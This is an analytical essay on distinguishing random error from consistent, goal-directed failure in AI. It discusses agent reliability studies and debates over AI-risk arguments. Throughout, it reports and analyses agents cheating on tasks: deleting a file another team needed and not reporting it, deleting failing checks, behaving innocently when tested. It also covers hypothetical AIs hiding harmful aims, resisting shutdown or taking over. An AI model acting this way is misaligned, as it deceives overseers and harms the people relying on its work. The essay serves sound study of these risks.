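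One of the researchers agreed with part of the criticism in a reply under the post, conceding that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The researcher also agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name. A more precise name would be "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether a model makes the same errors when it repeats a task. The researcher distinguished this from two things the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run are consistent with each other, as they were in the holiday example.

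Hägele and colleagues call their main measure "error-incoherence" in the revised paper. In their revised summary, they call the result about long tasks their most robust finding and describe the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent. They still think the results make industrial accidents more likely relative to the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for.

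They also give a warning of their own. Bias can arise in two ways, they point out, and they write it as a sum:

bias = bias from missing the training goal + bias from training on the wrong goal

Suppose a company wants an AI to repair programs and trains it to make the automatic checks pass. If the AI learns to delete any check that fails, it meets its training goal perfectly and does the same thing every time. The variance and the first kind of bias are both zero, but the programs are still broken. The tasks in the study had clear right answers, so the second kind of bias hardly came up. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers specify goals badly, this second bias would become the main source of error as models improve, because the other sources would shrink towards zero.

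### Running the same job five times

In a Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents, meaning they could use tools and take actions. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customers asking for refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

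Their twelve measures cover whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with faults and rewording, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. They tested repeatability by running each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where possible so that most of the variation would come from sources such as rounding and server load.

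If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1. Four runs one way and one the other score 0.36, and a split of three to two scores 0.04. An agent that approves the same refund request three times and refuses it twice is therefore close to the bottom of the scale. (An announcement of the first version, *New Paper*, gave scores of 30% to 75%, but the formula then in use wrongly gave zero to every task on which the runs weren't unanimous.)

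The researchers also compared the actions that agents took from one run to the next. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file, calculates and answers, and next time searches, calculates, opens the file and answers. It used each type of action equally often both times, so it scores 1 for action types. To score order, the researchers count the fewest insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one list of actions into the other, and divide by the length of the longer list. Here that takes two changes in a list of four, so the agent scores 0.5.

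Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, averaged over the two benchmarks. Four of the 15 agents show how much they differ:

| Tasks solved | Outcome consistency | Same types of action | Same order of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Outcome consistency is much higher than it would be if every task were a coin flip. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.20 over five runs, but the agent in the table that solves about half its tasks scored 0.55. It must therefore succeed reliably on some tasks and fail reliably on others. Rabanser and colleagues still call outcome consistency low across the board, and it is low for an airline that wants to treat its customers equally.

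The scores also allow a rough comparison with the *Hot Mess* paper. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and success is the target, the share of an agent's error that comes from variance is

(1 − outcome consistency) / (4 × (1 − share of tasks solved))

Across the 15 agents, the result ranges from 6% to 25%. Using only five runs slightly understates the true variation, and correcting for that raises the top figure to about 31%. By this measure, most of the agents' error was consistent.

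This is compatible with the finding that errors on long tasks are mostly erratic, because the two studies describe failure at different levels of detail. If the right answer is 19 and an agent says 14, then 17, then 22, it has failed all three times. That would count as perfectly consistent under Princeton's measure, while a measure based on the answers themselves would show a lot of variation. You could predict that this agent would fail again, but not which wrong answer it would give.

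### Does a varied route show planning?

All 15 agents were more consistent across runs in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and take it as a sign that the agents' planning is unstable. Part of the gap comes from the measures. They have different scales, and order is the harder test because two runs that use different actions can't match in order either.

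Varying the order of steps isn't necessarily a fault. Someone planning a trip can check the weather before the train times or afterwards. The agent that solved 80% of its tasks was about as consistent in its results as the one that solved 79%, but it varied the order of its steps much more, scoring 0.63 for consistency of order against 0.78. We would expect the same pattern from a driver who sometimes takes one bridge to the airport and sometimes the other.

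We would also expect varied routes with consistent outcomes from a system that can't plan at all, if the task is easy enough for many routes to work. The agent that solved only 16.7% of its tasks had the most varied routes. Its outcomes were fairly consistent because it usually failed. The same is true of the coin-tosser on the path with ten forks.

An obstacle, such as a closed road on the way to the airport, tests planning better, and the Princeton team created some by making tools fail. When the team injected faults into 20% of calls, most agents kept more than 95% of their accuracy. However, under the published procedure, a failed call got up to three retries, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls failed for good. An agent could do well without often having to find another way to its goal.

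The agents' stated confidence was a poor guide to which tasks they had failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. They then paired successes with failures and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%, and the agents scored between 54% and 75%. The agent that solved 80% of its tasks scored 54%, so a user could expect it to fail about one task in five, but its stated confidence would hardly help identify the failures.

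### What an average cheating rate leaves out

An AI agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it gets a task marked as done without doing what the user wanted. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company repeated each version of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

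OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), adds that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These differences are large enough that a business choosing an agent should care about them. But two agents that behave very differently could both average 8%. One might cheat every time in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, while the other has an 8% chance of cheating in every run of every scenario. If honest work is the target, the first agent's error-incoherence is zero and the second's is 92%.

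Someone who knew the first agent's record could predict exactly when it would cheat, at least in situations like those in the test. She could then keep it out of the situations where it cheats, or retrain it. She would have to check every run of the second agent, because it would almost certainly cheat at least once in 100 runs and she couldn't predict when.

GPT-6.2 Astra's average cheating rate rules out any scenario in which it always cheats, because one such scenario would by itself bring the average to 4%. It cheated in at most 20% of the runs of any one scenario, and the rate could be that high only if it never cheated in the others.

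Even separate rates for all 25 scenarios wouldn't show why an agent cheated. An agent that deletes the other team's file every time may have learned that only the free space counts, or it may misread the same instruction every time. An agent that deletes it in one run out of twelve may be careless, or it may want the space whatever it has to delete and only occasionally notice that file. The testers could find out more by locking the file and running the scenario again. A careless agent would probably stop and report that it couldn't free enough space, while one determined to free the space would look for something else to delete.

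## Which arguments about AI risk depend on confusing these?

Some people argue that because advanced AI is unpredictable, nobody can forecast a disaster, and others argue from the same premise that a disaster is likely. Both groups often start with one kind of unpredictability and then rely on another. We can't judge how large the risk is from this mistake alone, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

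### "Nobody can forecast what a smarter AI would do"

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. One objection is that if people can't predict how such a mind would act, they can't predict that it would kill them. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they answer that it is hard to predict Stockfish's moves but easy to predict the winner. They expect the same of AIs acting in the real world, with smarter AIs more likely to reach their goals.

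The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a similar objection about an earlier stage, the building of such an AI. In a video clip quoted in Häggström's *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), she says nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to perform to build something smarter than people, because anyone who could would have built it already. She concludes that there is no rational basis for concern.

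Häggström replies that this would rule out concern about any technology that doesn't exist yet. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, Szilard and Einstein had no rational basis for warning President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, since nobody yet knew how to build them.

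Hattiangadi argues that because we don't know the steps to superhuman AI, we don't know whether anyone will complete them. In 1990, nobody could have written the program that would beat Kasparov, but people could see that chess computers were getting stronger every year. She may still be right that the evidence for superhuman AI by 2030 is weak, but to show that, she would have to discuss the evidence, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

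The Stockfish comparison is weakened by the fact that we know Stockfish is trying to win at chess, while Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict". Someone who accepts both the comparison and this claim expects the AI to get what it wants but has no idea what that is. To forecast a disaster, she also needs to believe that almost anything it might want would be fatal to people. *The Problem*, a summary of MIRI's position by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), accordingly separates the claim that a superintelligence is very likely to have the wrong goals from the claim that one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

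An observer can combine the two claims by considering each aim the AI might have:

P(disaster) = Σ P(aim) × P(disaster, given that aim)

If an AI with an acceptable aim never causes a disaster, this is just the chance of an unacceptable aim multiplied by the chance that an AI with such an aim brings one about. With some invented figures:

| Chance of an unacceptable aim | Chance that such an AI causes a disaster | Forecast of disaster |
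|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 50% | 99% | about 50% |
| 99% | 10% | about 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

All four observers could be equally unable to predict the AI's next action, but they disagree about what goals the AI will have and whether it could achieve them.

### Can anyone guess what it will want?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants ended up wanting sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. They expect training to surprise developers in similar ways.

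Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay published by their AI company Mechanize, think natural selection is the wrong comparison for AI training and a child's upbringing is a closer one. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every number in the network. Someone raised in a culture where everybody thinks it is wrong to charge interest will very likely think so too. They add that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations absent from its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

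Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence, because developers trained it until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since he might be planning to poison everyone.

We trust the colleague because we have known many colleagues and hardly any were poisoners. Nobody has a similar record for superintelligent AIs, so the cookie example gives us little reason to trust them. The good behaviour of today's models is some evidence against harmful aims, because some AIs with such aims would have been too clumsy to hide them, and people would probably have noticed by now. It is weaker evidence against harmful aims in an AI that could hide them and had a reason to.

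In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objects that the book's reasoning would apply to any descendants who change, including human ones. We can't predict what people will want after centuries of cultural change either, and he thinks it would be absurd to conclude that they will kill anyone weaker than themselves. He also doubts that training tells us nothing about what an AI will want.

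Falk Lieder, commenting on a repost of Hanson's essay, thought even the taste for sucralose was predictable. Animals need a quick way to recognise useful things such as sugar, and anything new that triggers the same response will appeal to them too. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, doubted that anyone would have used this reasoning to predict peacocks' tails, poetry or monasteries. He allowed that it might show that surprises were likely, but not what they would be.

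A rough guess about an agent's goal may be enough to forecast some of what it will do. If you don't know where a lorry driver is going, you can still expect him to buy fuel. In the same way, an AI with almost any large goal would have a use for money, computers and electricity, and a reason to stop people switching it off. How far it would go to get these things depends on what else it cares about, just as a driver's other concerns usually lead him to pay for fuel rather than steal it.

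An AI with a bad aim might not achieve it. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the journalist Jakub Kraus (2025) suggests that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories would block many steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story. Cheap language models could also read an AI's messages for signs of a plot, and by then there might be billions of other capable AIs to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares think those other AIs might work together and leave people out.

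Stockfish always beats an amateur at chess, but both players start with the same pieces. An AI might start with far fewer resources than the people trying to stop it, and even a grandmaster can lose to a beginner if she plays without most of her pieces. A forecast of who would win therefore depends on how much stronger the planner is and how big its handicap is.

### "We can't know, so it will probably be fine"

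In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press or fossil fuels. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely, and he calls human extinction a distant possibility like all the others. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude "it'll be fine" from "we have literally no idea how it could go". Alexander had trouble finding a better version of Cowen's argument, but he suggested three.

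Cowen may have meant that disasters on this scale are so rare that we should expect AI not to cause one. Alexander asks what we would think if astronomers saw a spaceship 100 miles long approaching Earth. No alien ship has ever killed humanity, but that offers little reassurance because no alien ship has ever come. The historical precedents for AI are also ambiguous. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming killed everyone. But a more intelligent species of human ancestor has appeared about a dozen times, and by Alexander's account it wiped out the previous one every time.

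Or Cowen might have meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. But those futures need not be equally likely, so counting them doesn't give the probability of extinction. Alexander lists things the aliens might want, such as to study us, convert us or buy uranium. If all the possibilities were equally likely, 99 peaceful ones and one in which they kill us would make the chance of being killed 1%, and adding another hundred peaceful ones would halve it.

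The path with ten forks shows the problem with relying on the improbability of each scenario. The observer gives every route a chance of 1 in 1,024. If she concluded from this that the traveller was unlikely to reach the end, she would be right about the coin-tosser and wrong about the perfect planner. Many different series of events could likewise lead to human extinction, or to a future in which people flourish. Even if each detailed story about either outcome is very unlikely, we learn almost nothing from that about how likely the outcome is. Cowen himself forecasts a broad outcome, that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, while saying that nobody can foresee the details.

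Alexander's third suggestion was that Cowen treated anything unproven as impossible. Early in 2020, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread that way.

Alexander has a doubtful rule of his own, which is to assign 50% to any statement you are totally uncertain about. Suppose you know nothing about whether the aliens will attack, trade or fly past. You can't give each of these 50%, because the total would be 150%. If you give each a third, you are counting scenarios, which he told Cowen not to do. He doesn't use the rule for AI, though. He says he has thought about the question a lot and estimates a 33% chance of extinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical about such scenarios, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander's estimates have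 ranged from one in five to one in three.

Cowen's case for going ahead rests on more than ignorance. He expects AI to bring large benefits, perhaps including help with other threats to humanity, and he worries that China will lead if America waits. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without any idea whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground isn't an option because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He also supports AI safety research and has funded some of it.

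Comparing alternatives this way isn't a fallacy, but it requires rough odds for each. Cowen would have to show that going ahead quickly is better than going ahead slowly, and "radical agnosticism" gives him no way to do so. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, a LessWrong post, adds that uncertainty about a technology's long-term effects doesn't prevent predictions about its immediate ones. An engineer who doesn't know what nuclear power will do to civilisation can still say that a certain reactor design might melt down.

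Being unsure how large a risk is doesn't make it smaller. If you think a plane's chance of crashing is equally likely to be 1% or 21%, boarding makes sense only if you would accept an 11% chance. Kraus makes the same point to both camps when he writes that "Uncertainty cuts both ways."

### "It is unpredictable, so it is dangerous"

Yampolskiy gives a proof that nobody can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. He concludes from it that perfectly safe AI will always be impossible, although people can still make AI safer.

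Suppose Stockfish plays two games, one against you and one on your behalf against a rival. You can't predict its moves in either game, but you expect to lose the first and win the second. So being unable to predict a planner's moves is no reason by itself to fear the result. People often want a surgeon, a lawyer or a chess program to help them in ways they couldn't have foreseen. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that people use AI partly because it promises original, unpredictable results.

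Yampolskiy's other premise is that there are infinitely many ways to reach any desirable result and that most of them are unsafe, usually because of side effects. But a planner doesn't pick among them at random, so this doesn't by itself make an unsafe choice likely. If the quickest way to the airport is along the pavement, a friend who cares about pedestrians won't drive that way, but an AI told only to minimise the journey time might. Both would choose their routes skilfully, and the danger comes from the AI having no reason to avoid pedestrians.

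People can also guarantee some things about a program without predicting what it will do. A chess program that chooses from a correct list of legal moves will never make an illegal one, however strong it is. Nobody has a similar list of harmless actions for an AI that can use the internet. Yampolskiy may therefore be right that perfect safety is out of reach, but the lack of such a list is a better reason to think so than the unpredictability of the AI's choices. Being predictable would not make an AI perfectly safe, just as bridges are not perfectly safe even though engineers predict their behavior very accurately.

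Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025) that nobody can make language models reliably follow human values. Chess has more possible lines of play than the universe has atoms, and he thinks language models are vastly more complicated, with trillions of adjustable numbers and an unlimited range of possible prompts. Researchers can test a model in only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet, and they can't test how it would behave if it had power over humanity.

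He then compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Everything a model did before that date would fit both rules equally well. (The date has passed, but that settles nothing, because the second rule also required the model to gain power.)

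Arvan's headline is about unpredictability, but his example is about an unknown aim, which makes it a stronger argument than Yampolskiy's. A model following the second rule might be easy to predict from day to day and still turn against people later, and no test of its earlier behaviour could rule this out.

But two rules can fit the evidence equally well without being equally likely. If you start with odds of 99 to 1 that a model has learned the first rule rather than the second, and everything it does fits both, the odds stay at 99 to 1. Every loaf you have ever eaten fits both the theory that bread is nourishing and the theory that it will become poisonous next Tuesday, but you have no reason to believe the second theory. Arvan argues that a model with bad aims would have a reason to hide them. This explains why such a model might look safe, but it doesn't show that a model is likely to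 have bad aims.

He also claims that looking inside a model can't help, because researchers can only gather evidence about a few situations. But a calculator that starts adding a penny on 1 January must contain something that checks the date, and an engineer could find it in December. Researchers may not yet be able to find the equivalent in a neural network. If so, the obstacle is opacity, which better tools could reduce, rather than the number of possible prompts.

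Arvan proposes treating AIs as we treat people, with police, armed forces and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But if his argument rules out safety testing, it also rules out relying on deterrence, because an AI that respected the police for ten years might have learned to respect them only until it was strong enough to ignore them.

### "Even with its workings open, it is inherently chaotic"

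Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, whom Yampolskiy quotes, come close to saying that capable AI is chaotic by nature. They write that complex AI agents often have an "inherent unpredictability" that even their programmers can't overcome, and that some behaviour appears only when the agents interact with the world. They cite Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's work on the limits of computation. Yampolskiy adds Rice's theorem, according to which no method can decide for every program whether it will do a particular thing, such as produce a certain output.

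Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every possible program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from working out what a particular program will do. For example, anyone who can read the code of a two-line program can tell, without running it, that it will print "hello" and stop.

These results apply even when you know the program and its input exactly, so there is no measurement error to grow, as there is in chaos. Someone who argues that an AI is chaotic because we would have to run it to know what it will do has confused a lack of computation with a lack of precise measurements.

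Unpredictable details don't always lead to unpredictable results. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied systems like Rule 30, in which cells in a grid follow simple rules. Some of these systems have no shortcut for predicting every cell, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld could predict their large-scale behaviour with simpler rules that left out the small details. Similarly, we can predict that a kettle will boil without following every molecule in it. Such a simplification isn't always possible, though. For example, we can't reliably forecast whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three weeks ahead.

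A planner can look chaotic because it reacts strongly to some small changes. Moving one pawn by one square may turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder, and Stockfish will then choose another move. But Stockfish reacts to differences that affect who wins, so showing the same position in a different font or running the program in a warmer room should not change its move. In the chaotic map *x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*), almost any difference eventually changes the outcome, including one in the tenth decimal place.

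Rahwan and Cebrian's argument is stronger when they mention interaction. Several capable AIs with conflicting aims might produce a result that nobody could foresee, as a game between two equally strong players does. Their programmers might understand each AI's code and aims perfectly and still not know which would win. This uncertainty doesn't require chaos, and it would mostly disappear if one AI were much stronger than the others.

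### "We can read it and repeat it, so it is safe"

Amodei comes close to the opposite mistake when he traces many AI risks to opacity. But he offers his "brain scan" as a way to find faults and doesn't claim that finding them is enough. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares reply to such hopes that people may find a problem and still not know how to fix it.

Todd explains in *Why AI won't do what we want by default* that fixing a model is hard because developers can't directly specify how it should behave. They can only watch what it does and adjust its trillions of numbers when it does something they want.

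Suppose a company trains 100 models, and 50 of them have a harmful aim. A scan catches 90% of the harmful ones and never raises a false alarm. The company retrains any model that fails, scans it again and repeats this until it passes. How many harmful models end up with a clean scan depends on how often retraining works:

| Chance that retraining corrects the aim | Harmful models that eventually pass |
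|---|---|
| 50% | 9 of 100 |
| 10% | 26 of 100 |
| 0% | 50 of 100 |

In the middle row, five harmful models pass the first scan. Each time the company retrains one of the other 45, there is a 10% chance that the retraining corrects the model's aim and a 9% chance that the model stays harmful but passes the next scan. About 21 of the 45 eventually pass while still harmful. The scan is the same in all three rows, but in the last row it only causes delay. The company would do better to discard every model that failed, since only 5 of the 55 models that passed the first scan would be harmful, but it would lose 45 models it had paid to train.

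Repeatability offers even less protection. If engineers fix the random draw and control the rounding, an AI will do the same thing every time it gets the same input. This helps them reproduce a failure and look for its cause, but only after they have noticed it. If the AI behaves well on a test once, they learn nothing more by repeating that test 1,000 times under these conditions.

### What each remedy leaves alone

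| Remedy | What it helps with | What remains if a capable planner has the wrong aim |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging several answers | Errors that vary between runs | The aim, which the AI may now pursue more reliably |
| Fixing the random seed | Variation caused by random draws | The aim, and surprises whenever the input changes |
| Interpretability | Hidden mechanisms, possibly including the aim itself | The work of correcting what people find |
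| Testing | Unknown abilities, and faults that appear under test conditions | Anything the planner can hide until the test is over |

Averaging could even make things worse. Three travellers who were each right 95% of the time raised their chance of getting through the ten forks from 60% to 93% by voting at each one. Voting would help them just as much if they were on their way to rob a bank. Some of today's AI systems might fail to carry out a harmful plan because they lose track of it halfway. A developer who fixed these lapses without checking the system's goals would remove that protection.

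Tests can support precise claims about random faults. If an AI fails with probability *p* on each run, its chance of passing 1,000 runs in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so after 1,000 clean runs a tester can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This assumes that the AI behaves the same way in the test as in use. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, who found that AIs can tell when someone is testing them and act innocently to pass tests they would otherwise fail. Another 1,000 clean runs of the same test on such an AI wouldn't make the tester's claim about real use more reliable.

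Combining remedies can cover some of these gaps. A tester who can look inside a model might check whether it has recognised that it is being tested, and can use any suspicious mechanism found in a scan to help choose which situation to test next. This still depends on developers being willing to delay or abandon a model that fails.

### When is unpredictability a good reason for caution?

An AI can be too unpredictable for some jobs even if it has no harmful aim. If each use carries an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error, there is a 63% chance of at least one such error in 1,000 uses. That may be tolerable in a program that suggests recipes but not in one that controls a dam. People living downstream would have good reason to object even if the engineers knew the odds exactly.

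Yampolskiy quotes a legal scholar, Bathaee, who fears that unpredictable AI will let its users impose costs on other people that they can't afford to pay for. Randomness by itself wouldn't cause this problem. Insurers can't predict which drivers will crash this year, but they know from past records roughly how many will, and they charge enough to pay the claims. They often can't estimate the odds for a new AI, because they have no such records and nobody knows its abilities or understands how it works. A company that wants to put such an AI in charge of something valuable can reasonably start with a small job and a limit on the damage it can do.

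It also matters whether people can undo the result. Suppose an AI proposes new timings for a city's traffic lights, and the engineers can't see why they should work. They can try the timings for a week and switch back if the jams get worse. Nobody can try out a newly designed virus in the same way, because it may keep spreading after the trial ends. Kraus finds the case for certain doom unproven but still thinks even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

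Reversible trials work best against honest mistakes and random faults. A capable planner with a harmful aim could run the city's traffic lights well for years, until the engineers trusted it with something they couldn't reverse.
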